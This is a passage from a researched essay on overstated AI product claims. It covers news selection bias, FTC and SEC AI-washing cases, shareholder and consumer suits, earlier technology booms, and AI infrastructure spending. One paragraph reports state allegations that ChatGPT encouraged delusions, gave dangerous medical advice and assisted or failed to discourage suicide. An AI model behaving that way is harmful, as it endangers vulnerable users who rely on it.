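where f is the true share of launches that fail, a is the chance that a failure attracts a reporter, and b is the chance that any other launch attracts a critical follow-up. Suppose that 5% of launches fail and that reporters investigate 80% of the failures but only 2% of the rest. Failures then make up 68% of the published cases. If half of all launches failed, they would make up 98%. The news would look bleak either way, although one of these industries fails ten times as often as the other.

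Leaks add to the problem because staff have more reason to pass documents to a journalist when a product is failing, so the private doubts behind a successful launch may never come out. Famous successes such as ChatGPT are a selected group too, because few people remember the research previews that nobody used.

To estimate how often claims hold up, a researcher would need to start from a full list of launches, including those no journalist mentioned.

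## Court and regulator records of AI claims

Courts and regulators can order a company to hand over documents that a reporter would see only if somebody leaked them. Their files can establish what a company claimed and what evidence it held at the time. But because most of the American cases settled, many of the accusations never went to trial.

### The legal test for an advertising claim

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Its test for advertisements comes from two 1980s policy statements and applies to AI as it does to any other product.

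A case starts with what a reasonable buyer would take the advert to mean. The FTC (1983) looks at the advert's overall impression, and if the advert is aimed at a particular group, it considers how a reasonable member of that group would read it. A company is not liable for every odd misreading, so "Danish pastry" isn't deceptive just because a few people think all of it comes from Denmark. But if reasonable buyers could understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. A seller of an "agentic" tool therefore can't always defend the claim by citing the term's narrow technical meaning. Small print may not correct a false headline, because many people read only the headline.

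The claim also has to be factual. Puffery is boasting that the law does not treat as a statement of fact. *On Puffery* (Tushnet, 2019) quotes a federal appeals court that recognised two forms: a boast so exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it, and a claim of superiority so vague that it is only an opinion. Whether a phrase is puffery can also depend on its context. One company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that this was puffery. The FTC disagreed, because the phrase lent weight to the company's other, grossly exaggerated claims.

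"Magic design", a phrase Zhu and colleagues found in AI adverts, would probably count as puffery on its own, but "10x more efficient" probably would not, because a buyer could measure it. A seller with no evidence therefore has a legal reason to stay vague.

A factual claim must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect what people buy. The FTC presumes that any express claim in an advert is material.

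The company must also have had a "reasonable basis" for the claim before publishing it, a rule the FTC explained in a statement attached to a 1984 decision. A company that says "tests prove" must have the tests. Otherwise, the evidence it needs depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. If the firm selling the shop its drafting tool advertised a 30% time saving, it could hardly use the cost of testing as an excuse for not testing, because a timed trial on about 90 emails could detect an effect that large.

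A company that publishes a claim without a reasonable basis breaks the law, even if the claim later turns out to be true. If it does, the FTC may drop the case or narrow its order.

The FTC is slower to sue over cheap, frequently bought products that people can easily judge for themselves, because their sellers depend on repeat customers. Many AI products fall outside this exception because their benefits are hard to check.

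### Workado's 98% claim

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool to detect AI-written text. On its website, the company advertised 98.3% accuracy and said the tool was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. For about a year, unlimited use cost $49 a month.

According to the FTC's complaint *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had neither built nor tested the model behind its AI text detector. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took the 98.3% figure from the students' results on academic text, although it promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing. It also promised to detect text from Bard, Claude and GPT-4, which the students had not used in training.

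Workado fails each step of the legal test on these facts. A marketer would reasonably expect the figure to apply to marketing copy, a precise percentage is not puffery, and the company had evidence only for a different kind of text.

The students had also published results for non-academic writing. Their model's best overall accuracy on a mix of human and AI text was 74.5%, and it caught 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The FTC described the 53% as the tool's accuracy rate in a press release, where an official said that it "did no better than a coin toss". That undersells the tool. Suppose that both figures come from a single test with equal numbers of human and AI texts. Then

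74.5% = (53.2% + share of human texts correctly recognised) / 2

so the model recognised about 96% of the human texts. It would have wrongly accused about 4% of human writers, whereas a coin would have accused half of them. Workado's claim was still far too high for the text its customers submitted, but the regulator's comparison was misleading too.

The FTC charged that Workado's claim was false or misleading, or that the company could not substantiate it at the time. The agency can win on lack of substantiation alone, without proving how badly a product works.

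Workado settled with the FTC without paying anything. The terms, set out in the agency's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), require it to have evidence "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness" for any future claim about its detectors and to describe that evidence on the product's web page within a day of making the claim. The FTC finalized the order by a 3–0 vote. The timeliness requirement could matter for AI products, which change quickly. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standard of evidence for AI performance is still developing.

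### Operation AI Comply and later cases

In September 2024, the FTC announced five cases called Operation AI Comply. Three were against schemes that sold people online stores and said AI would help make the stores profitable. The FTC alleged that one, Ascend Ecom, had defrauded customers of at least $25 million, and that another, FBA Machine, had cost its customers more than $15.9 million. The other two cases were against DoNotPay, which sold legal help, and Rytr, which sold a writing assistant. The agency has since brought more cases over AI claims.

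| Company | Its claim | The FTC's allegation | Financial outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | A "robot lawyer" could stand in for a human one | It never tested whether the service was as good as a lawyer | $193,000 |
| Evolv | AI scanners would detect weapons and ignore harmless objects | The scanners missed some weapons and stopped people over harmless objects | No payment, but some schools could cancel contracts |
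| Growth Cave | Software would automate nearly all the work of setting up and running an online course | Users had to do much of the work by hand | $48.6 million judgment, partly suspended |
| Air AI | AI could replace customer service staff and help buyers earn large sums | Buyers often failed to recover what they had paid | $18 million judgment, $50,000 payable |
| Cox Media Group and two partners | AI could target adverts using conversations picked up by smart devices | The service used no voice data | $930,000 |

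The FTC said DoNotPay employed no lawyers. The company also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address. The FTC now forbids it to claim, without evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer. Legal AI has improved greatly since then, but the case depended on what DoNotPay had tested when it made the claim.

Two months after launching AI Comply, the FTC took action against Evolv, which sold scanners to schools. The agency alleged that one scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. Under the FTC's factors, a seller needs stronger evidence for a claim if someone could get hurt when it is false.

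Growth Cave sold business opportunities, including courses that buyers could supposedly run with its "GrowthBox" software. The law firm DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026) quotes the company's promise to "automate nearly 100% of the process". According to the FTC, buyers themselves had to upload adverts, set appointments and enter messages to customers. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Relief* (2026) bans the company and one of its chief executives from misrepresenting that AI will make a product more profitable, effective or efficient. In the order, they neither admit nor deny the FTC's allegations.

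In its complaint against Air AI, the FTC (2025) alleged that some customers, many of them small business owners, had lost as much as $250,000. According to the complaint, the company promised refunds to anyone who did not earn a certain amount, typically two or three times what they had paid, but rarely paid them.

Cox Media Group's "Active Listening" service is a clear case of AI washing. The FTC alleged that Cox and two smaller marketing firms told customers that a special algorithm could detect relevant conversations. Quartz (2026) reports that customers instead got email lists that the firms had bought from data brokers and resold at higher prices. The FTC (2026) made the orders final in August.

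### What changed under the new administration

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025, the agency set aside its order against Rytr. It concluded that the facts in its complaint did not amount to a violation and that the order did not benefit consumers, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

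The FTC brought its case against Rytr over a function that generated customer reviews from very little input, not over overclaiming. The agency argued that the function's likely only use was to produce fake reviews. Two of the five commissioners voted against the case in 2024. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, now chairs the agency, and the law firm Hogan Lovells sees their dissents as the groundwork for the decision to vacate the order. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the agency's new position that it should not condemn a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

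The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the FTC has become more tolerant of false claims. The agency completed the cases against Workado, Growth Cave and Air AI under Ferguson. But a lawyer at Frankfurt Kurnit counted more reopened orders in 2025 than in any earlier year and warned that other settled cases may also be reopened.

Lawyers disagree about how active the agency has been. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen new AI-washing cases in 2025, while DLA Piper counts three between April 2025 and February 2026. The counts cover different periods and probably use different definitions of an AI case. Both come from firms that advise companies on these rules, so the firms have some interest in making enforcement seem active.

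Fleischaker also finds that many of the recent cases concern claims made to other businesses. In several, the FTC charged both the seller that used deceptive marketing material and the suppliers that provided it. A software firm could therefore be liable for a false sales pitch it wrote for a reseller.

In July 2026, the FTC also proposed a policy statement warning that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's output to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states (reported in Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). This new use of the idea of deception has more to do with a dispute over state regulation than with whether products work.

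### Claims made to investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors. A false or misleading statement must be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the total information available. For uncertain events, courts consider both how likely the event is and how much it would matter. A start-up's false statement about an unfinished product can therefore be material if the company's success depends on that product.

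The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases against investment advisers in March 2024. *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* (Velikodny, 2026) describes how Delphia claimed that its AI used clients' data to give them an investing advantage, although it admitted during an SEC examination that it had not developed this capability. Global Predictions made claims about its AI's performance that it could not substantiate. Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty and Global Predictions paid $175,000.

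In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold voice AI for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said that its product eliminated the need for human order-takers, but the SEC found that people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. It imposed no fine, citing Presto's cooperation and poor finances.

Velikodny also cites Destiny Robotics, which the SEC accused of promising a sophisticated humanoid robot that it could not realistically build on its stated schedule. That resembles vaporware, except that the alleged victims were investors. Velikodny wants the SEC to treat every unsubstantiated AI claim as material. This would make enforcement simpler, but it would also cover claims too trivial to affect anyone's decision to invest.

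Shareholders can also sue, and Fleischaker reports that they have filed multiple class actions over AI washing in 2026. A class action lets many people with similar claims sue together, so suing can be worthwhile even if each of them lost little. These suits also reach large companies that regulators have mostly left alone.

### Suits against leading developers in 2026

In August, a shareholder sued Microsoft in federal court in Washington state. Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy* reports the allegation that executives routinely praised the company's AI products and its partnership with OpenAI while Microsoft was breaking copyright law to train models and falling behind other developers. The suit followed a fall in the share price that lost investors money, but the shareholder still has to prove that the executives misled them.

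Anthropic faces a proposed class action over how much use customers get from the most expensive Claude subscriptions. In November, a magistrate judge in California narrowed the case but refused to dismiss it, calling the advertising "plausibly misleading", according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. At this stage, a judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim, so the ruling does not establish that Anthropic misled anyone. Because the dispute is about the amount of usage, showing that the model is highly capable would not settle it.

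Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over safety on 14 October, as Florida had in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

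A claim of safety is hard to test from outside the company. With so many users, terrible individual cases could occur even if the product were safer than the alternatives, and a low average rate of harm could hide a serious danger to a small group. OpenAI's internal tests and incident reports would be better evidence of what it knew when it described ChatGPT as safe. The states can demand these records if their lawsuits reach discovery.

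### Penalties compared with the money at stake

The settlement with Air AI shows how weak a penalty can be. The FTC obtained an $18 million judgment but suspended nearly all of it because the company and its operators could not pay. They owe $50,000, less than 0.3% of the judgment. AI Law Wiki's *News FTC Air AI Settlement 2026*, a weaker source, reports that the company took in about $19 million. The operators are also banned from selling business opportunities, which may deter them more than the payment does.

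Growth Cave's executives will lose much more under their settlements with the FTC, which require the two chief executives to sell assets including a multimillion-dollar house, a Rolls-Royce and a Ferrari. The FTC alleged that customers had lost nearly $50 million. A court froze assets three days after the FTC filed its complaint in February 2025. A quick freeze can leave more money for refunds than a large judgment against a company that has already spent the money.

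Private suits can produce larger sums, but they also involve larger businesses. Apple's settlement over its Siri adverts would pay each eligible owner only about $7 if all of them filed a claim.

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive advert. It can seek refunds, but in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not get them through its main power to seek court injunctions. The FTC can get refunds more easily when a company has also broken a specific regulation, such as the rules on selling business opportunities. A company that breaks a final FTC order faces penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, so a second false claim could cost Workado far more than its first. If each day of a false advert counted as one violation, a year of it could cost $19.4 million.

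Britain allows heavier penalties for a first offence. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide for itself that a company has misled consumers and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. British advertising rules also require sellers to hold documentary evidence for factual claims before publishing them, much as in the United States. But the fines are meant to protect consumers, whereas the FTC also acts for small businesses like Air AI's customers. A large maximum fine will deter few companies unless the regulator is willing to impose large fines.

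### Why enforcers choose easy cases

FTC staff described three of the first five AI Comply cases as "oldies but not-so-goodies" (quoted by the law firm Reed Smith), meaning familiar business-opportunity schemes with AI added to the pitch. These cases are relatively easy to win because the promised income is a number, customers can say what they earned, and a jury does not need to understand how a language model works.

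A claim that office software saves workers 30% of their time would be harder to challenge. The seller might have a customer survey, a small pilot and an expert to defend both, and the FTC would have to show that this evidence was not a reasonable basis for the claim. A regulator with limited staff may prefer to pursue a scheme that has taken people's savings. That is often the right choice, but it leaves few official rulings on the claims most business buyers meet.

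The case files cannot show how often AI claims are false. DLA Piper reports that Ferguson said in December 2025 that AI companies' claims were "not infrequently" wildly inaccurate, but a regulator mostly examines companies that have already attracted suspicion.

The National Advertising Division, an industry body, questioned Google's Gemini video and Apple's Siri adverts. Fleischaker lists the faults the division repeatedly finds in AI advertising, including productivity claims based on users' impressions instead of measurements. The division's decisions don't have the force of law, but regulators and private lawyers can cite them.

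## Earlier technology booms: what was promised and when the benefit came

Most AI products are too new for anyone to know their long-term value. Railways, electric motors, computers and the internet are old enough that we can compare what promoters promised, what investors lost and when users gained. All four are general-purpose technologies, meaning they are used throughout the economy, keep improving, and bring their full benefit only after other things change around them.

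### British railways in the 1840s

Railway promoters in the 1840s promised British investors large and lasting profits. The promise had some basis, because a railway boom in the 1830s had seemed to collapse but then made money for its investors, as the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko recounts in *This time is different* (2010). Parliament, which had to approve each line, authorised 91 miles of railway in 1843 and 4,538 miles in 1846.

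Investors put about £44 million into railways in 1847, when the national budget was about £50 million. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, equates this to more than $1 trillion in the American economy when he was writing. The novelist Charlotte Brontë held railway shares that originally cost £50, rose to £120, and were worth £20 by the end of 1849.

The trains worked, but the revenue forecasts were wrong. Odlyzko argues that investors could have known this, because trustworthy figures already showed there would be too little demand for so many lines. Prominent critics warned the investors, but they kept paying until the lines opened. In 1855 the *Economist* called the railways "an honour to our age and country" but commercially "great failures".

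Passengers and businesses gained as each line opened, but it took more than a century for anyone to estimate by how much. In 1970 the economic historian Gary Hawke calculated that doing without railways in 1865 would have cost England and Wales up to about a tenth of their national income. His figure depends on what transport by canal and coach would have cost in a country without trains. Contemporaries and modern observers have considered the network inefficient, so the gain could have been larger, though Odlyzko (2016) thinks central planning would probably have produced a worse network.

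### Electric motors in factories

The first speculative boom in electricity was in lighting. In the first five months of 1882, British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital. In mid-May, shares in the London company selling Charles Brush's arc lamps lost £600,000 in value in three days, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019).

In factories, the main problem with electricity was the long wait for its benefits. The economist Paul David examined this delay in his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer". In 1900, about 20 years after the first power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories (Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*).

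A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that turned every machine through belts and shafts. According to History News Network, this led owners to stack the floors around the engine. Many later added electric motors to the existing shafts and kept the old engines as idle spares, so they paid for two systems. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use single-storey buildings, and shut down one section without stopping the rest.

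That required a new factory, and the old ones still worked. According to an online summary of David's paper, *The Dynamo & the Computer*, the best electric factories appeared first in fast-growing industries such as tobacco and transport equipment, which needed new buildings anyway. The benefit showed up in national figures only in the 1920s. David attributed about half of that decade's acceleration in manufacturing productivity to the spread of electric motors. He based this estimate on a comparison of industries that adopted motors at different rates, so it may include the effects of other modernisation among the fast adopters.

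### Office computers and Solow's remark

Companies began buying computers in the 1950s, expecting them to make office work much more efficient. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." His remark became known as the Solow paradox. Any wasted spending was spread over thousands of company budgets, with no single crash in which to count the losses.

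Computers may have been too small a part of the economy for their benefit to show up in national statistics. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated in 1994 that computers made up only about 2% of the value of American companies' equipment and buildings. The benefit appeared sooner in studies of individual companies. In 1996 Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt reported that computers had contributed substantially to output at 367 large firms between 1987 and 1991, although their estimate may be too high if well-run firms also bought more computers.

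Growth in American output per hour rose from about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995 to nearly 3% a year over the following decade. The investor Ruchir Sharma credits the internet, which connected the computers that companies already had (虎嗅网's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026)). Growth slowed again after that decade.

### The internet and telecoms boom

Internet start-ups in the late 1990s told investors that the company that grew fastest would dominate its market and that profits would follow. The online toy shop eToys had revenue of $30 million in 1999, as much as Toys "R" Us could take in sales in one day. In February 2000, investors valued eToys at $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us. eToys closed 13 months later with its shares at nine cents. The Nasdaq share index fell 77% between March 2000 and September 2002, and investors lost $4.4 trillion.

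Telecoms companies were meanwhile laying cables for traffic that did not arrive in time. Executives at WorldCom said internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year, but two researchers at AT&T estimated in 1998 that it was doubling about once a year. By Odlyzko's figures, the American long-distance fibre networks and the 3G mobile licences auctioned in Europe each cost roughly 100 billion dollars or euros.

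Some users had already benefited when the crash came. Brynjolfsson, Yu Hu and Michael Smith estimated in 2003 that the wider choice at online bookshops was worth $731 million to $1.03 billion to American customers in 2000. Even investors who chose well waited longer. Amazon's shares fell 94% and took nearly ten years to recover, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Decoding the AI Bubble*. Pets.com was right that people would buy pet supplies online, and by 2025 they bought 55% of pet food that way. Its shareholders did not benefit, because the company ran out of money within a year of going public.

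### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have proposed what they call the productivity J-curve to explain these delays. To benefit from a general-purpose technology, companies have to retrain staff and redesign how they work. Statisticians count a new machine as output but mostly don't count a redesigned process, so a company that moves workers from making goods to redesigning its work looks less productive. Later the new process helps the company make more, and statisticians treat the whole increase as greater efficiency, although part of it is a return on the earlier investment.

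Suppose a company makes goods worth 10,000 a year and pays 10,000 for its workers and machines. In the second year, it assigns a tenth of its resources to a redesign, which is worth the 1,000 it costs. In the third year, everyone returns to normal work and output rises to 11,000. Wear and a normal return on the redesign come to 300 a year.

| | Year 1: before | Year 2: redesign | Year 3: after |
|---|---|---|---|
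| Goods made | 10,000 | 9,000 | 11,000 |
| Redesign work, missing from official output | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Workers and machines | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Use of the redesign, missing from official inputs | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Official productivity | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Corrected productivity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.07 |

Official productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 22%, while corrected productivity stays level and then rises by 7%. The official figures therefore understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later, tracing a rough J on a graph.

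In a 2021 paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in official figures, after adjusting for hidden investment linked to computer hardware and software. They inferred the size of this investment partly from companies' stock market values, so overpriced shares would inflate the estimate.

A seller whose product saves no time can easily use the theory as an excuse, saying that its customers are still in the dip. If that is true, those customers should be able to identify the retraining or redesign they are paying for, and the gain should eventually arrive. The J-curve also doesn't justify an advert that promises savings from the first day.

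### Earlier AI booms

The early AI researcher Bruce Buchanan described the history of AI as one of "fantasies, possibilities, demonstrations, and promises" (quoted in Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski, 2024, *Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence*). In the three best-known early booms, the demonstrations were real but much narrower than the promises.

| Boom | What researchers showed | What they or their backers only forecast |
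|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, from 1954 | A computer translated more than 60 selected Russian sentences, using 250 words and six grammar rules | Practical translation in important fields within three to five years |
| Perceptron, 1958 | A computer learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after 50 attempts | A machine that would walk, talk, see, write and be conscious |
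| Expert systems, 1980s | Programs matched specialists at narrow tasks | Computers that would reason and converse in everyday language within about ten years |

In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, a simple neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The Navy had funded the work, and the *New York Times* reported a forecast of a conscious machine after the demonstration. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest perceptrons could not learn certain tasks, such as telling whether a picture contains an odd or even number of dots. Networks with more layers can learn them, and today's language models are networks of this kind. Machines can now talk, see and write, but the 1958 forecast was still an overclaim because the only evidence for it was a computer sorting marked cards.

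In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the American government, reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. The committee saw no prospect of useful machine translation soon and recommended research on language and on tools to help translators. American funding for machine translation then shrank. A well-measured economic benefit came almost 50 years after the report, when eBay introduced a translation system in 2014. Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu found that the system raised American sellers' exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America through the site by 10.9%.

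In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. His 1973 report concluded that no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised". One of his main reasons was that methods for solving small problems failed on larger ones. A program that considers ten options at each of three steps has 1,000 sequences to check, but with 12 steps it has a trillion. British funding fell sharply after the report. Lighthill described the programs of his day fairly, but his forecasts were less reliable, because researchers later found ways for programs to learn which few options were worth checking.

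Expert systems applied rules that programmers had collected from specialists. One of them, Stanford's MYCIN, recommended antibiotics. In a 1979 test, experts rated treatments for ten patients without knowing who had chosen them. The experts found MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five specialists at Stanford. Hospitals never used MYCIN in routine care, so patients did not benefit from its strong performance.

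The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system, XCON, to choose compatible parts for customers' orders. By 1986, XCON was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Such successes helped to sell expert systems for much less orderly work, where the rules were harder to write and keep up to date. Sales of Lisp machines, expensive computers built for AI programs, collapsed in 1987 as ordinary computers became able to run the same programs. Japan's Fifth Generation project began in 1982 with a more ambitious goal, machines that could hold a conversation, and ended a decade later without producing them.

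People in the field call the slumps of the mid-1970s and early 1990s "AI winters". *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) argues that the name is misleading, because AI is a bundle of technologies and many of them kept improving when funding was low. The name also suggests that slumps must recur, as winters do.

*我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, collected 239 public promises about AI that named a target year. About 10% came true on time. The typical unmet promise had already taken 3.7 times as long as its maker had allowed. Of 95 promises about self-driving vehicles, six came true. Bold promises are the easiest to find in old news reports, so more cautious developers may have a better record.

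### What makes a bubble likely

Several of these booms ended in a crash, but the investors' bets may still have been reasonable. Goldfarb and Kirsch distinguish a boom and bust, in which prices rise and then fall sharply, from a bubble, in which investors are also fooled. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929 and were down to $15 in 1932, but the prices alone aren't enough to tell whether this was a bubble.

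Goldfarb and Kirsch identify four conditions that make a bubble more likely:

- **Uncertainty about who will profit and how.** In the early 1920s, nobody knew whether the money in radio would come from broadcasting, selling sets or making equipment for stations.
- **Firms tied to one technology.** Investors need shares that rise and fall with the technology, and such firms also make better stories than a large company with many products.
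- **A compelling story.** A dramatic event can persuade many people of the same future. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927, 127 aviation companies sold shares to the public.
- **Novice investors.** They are more likely to think that they understand how a familiar product will make money.

The conditions come from a study of 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970. Goldfarb and Kirsch read histories and old newspapers to judge how far the conditions applied to each one, and ranked the technologies by how likely they were to produce a bubble. They then compared this ranking with the speculation that occurred, using share prices where they could find them and a measure they call "frothiness". They deliberately included technologies without a bubble, such as insulin, which transformed the treatment of children with diabetes but attracted no speculation.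 They also applied the framework to 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and laparoscopic surgery.

Their best example is Brush's arc lamp, which went on sale in both Cleveland and London. In Cleveland, a small group of wealthy businessmen funded the company and mostly kept their shares. In London, small investors could easily buy shares and had up to two weeks to pay for them, and a bubble followed. The lamps were the same, so the difference must have come from the two markets. But British law may also have encouraged speculation, because it gave lighting companies temporary local monopolies.

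Goldfarb and Kirsch's framework is partly circular. They call a boom and bust a bubble if novices rushed in and a clear story accompanied it, then list novices and stories among the causes of bubbles. A fairer test would be whether the listed causes predict booms and busts of any kind. Goldfarb and Kirsch also knew how the old stories had turned out when they judged how strong those stories were.

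They admit that some technologies met the conditions without producing a bubble, but their university's Robert H. Smith School of Business was less careful, claiming in *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (2019) that the conditions help to separate wild speculation from reasonable risk "in every instance".

A larger survey suggests that busts are common when a technology needs a lot of construction. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of roughly 200 such booms ended in a bust, with share prices falling by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. But bubbles are hard to recognise at the time. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an index based on 170 years of articles in the *Economist*. The index gave a 94% probability of a bubble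 before the dot-com crash, but its creators also found that financial journalists constantly warn of crashes that never come.

### Do technologies follow Gartner's hype cycle?

The hype cycle, which Gartner introduced in 1995, has five stages. A breakthrough attracts attention, expectations peak, disappointment sets in, understanding improves, and the technology reaches a plateau of productive use. The cycle is comforting for anyone whose product has just disappointed its buyers, because it presents recovery as the next stage.

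Gartner's own charts give the curve little support. In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany reviewed the firm's yearly charts of emerging technologies since 2000. Of more than 200 technologies, over 50 appeared in only one year, and only a handful moved through the stages roughly in order. The *Economist* did a similar exercise in 2024 and estimated that about a fifth of technologies complete the whole cycle. Some became widely used without going through a trough. Of those that fell into the trough, about six in ten did not recover.

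Harro van Lente, who described how promises turn into requirements, tested the hype curve in another way in 2013. He and two colleagues compared hype about internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and found that the peaks and troughs differed greatly in shape. When a field had several possible uses, people could shift their hopes from one to the next without a deep slump.

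The charts are an imperfect record, because Gartner's analysts place each technology by judgement and the vertical axis has no units. A technology may also disappear from the main chart because Gartner has renamed it or moved it to a specialised chart. Such disappearances would make the cycle look rarer than it is, but accounting for them would hardly show that recovery normally follows disappointment.

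### Booms that people forget

Railways, electricity, computers and the internet all proved valuable in the end, which is partly why people still write about them. A history of famous booms therefore makes lasting value look like the normal result. Goldfarb and Kirsch avoided studying only famous booms by including quiet successes such as insulin, but they took their sample from lists of innovations that historians already considered important, so it still favors technologies that lasted. Gartner's charts are more useful here because its analysts chose the technologies before anyone knew which would last.

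The same bias affects the argument that hype is useful because it funds new technology. In *The Bubble Triangle*, the finance historians William Quinn and John Turner point out that a bubble can also encourage people to start companies and produce technology that others build on. They mention railways, bicycles, cars and fibre optics, all of which people still use.

Some booms left much less behind. Canals were useful, but railways made many of them redundant within decades, as EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) notes. Passenger airships had an even shorter life. In 1929 the developers of the Empire State Building announced a mast where airships would moor and let passengers off. The technology seemed proven, since the *Graf Zeppelin* flew more than a million miles without injuring a passenger, and in 1936 the *Hindenburg* carried about a thousand people across the North Atlantic.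 No passenger service used the mast. In May 1937, the *Hindenburg* burned in New Jersey and 36 people died. Interest in airships collapsed, and two years later Pan American began carrying passengers across the Atlantic by aeroplane.

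## The generative-AI wave compared with earlier booms

Generative AI has spread and improved faster than railways, electricity or the internet did. But as in earlier booms, investors are paying for capacity before anyone knows how much customers will spend to use it.

| | Earlier booms | Generative AI by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of adoption | Electric motors supplied under 5% of American factory power after about 20 years | ChatGPT had about 100 million users within two months |
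| Spending against revenue | Railway and telecoms companies built far more than early demand could pay for | Five companies have committed over $3 trillion; OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $100 billion a year |
| Rate of improvement | The price of electricity fell by roughly 5% a year | The cost of a given test score falls about 13-fold a year |
| Delay before measurable benefit | About 40 years before electric motors lifted national productivity | Months for some tasks; no large effect on national output yet |
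| What remains if investors lose | Track, power stations and cables that lasted for decades | Buildings, power supplies, short-lived chips and downloadable models |

### Speed of adoption

EconoFact wrote in December 2025 that people and firms had adopted chatbots much faster than earlier computing technologies. People could take up chatbots quickly because they already had phones and computers, whereas a factory owner often needed a new building to get the most from electric motors. Use has since become more frequent, and in October Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled.

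AI can be widely used and still assist with only a small share of work. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters on one panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%, so people still did about 94% of tasks without AI.

Fast adoption also leaves less time for warnings to spread. Thousands of companies can subscribe to an untested AI product before any of them has finished measuring its effects.

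### Spending against revenue

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg figure reported in Ifeng's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). About $1.3 trillion is for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. The companies had already spent heavily, and in July *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) reported that they were expected to add $745 billion in 2026.

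By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) of about $100 billion, according to Todd. This figure isn't directly comparable with the $3 trillion in spending commitments, because some of those commitments run for up to 30 years and some pay for consumer gadgets or content licences. The revenue figure also leaves out what the five companies earn from AI themselves.

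A better test asks how much AI revenue a data centre needs each year. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, give a simple condition:

yearly AI revenue ≥ investment / useful life + running costs + (cost of capital × investment)

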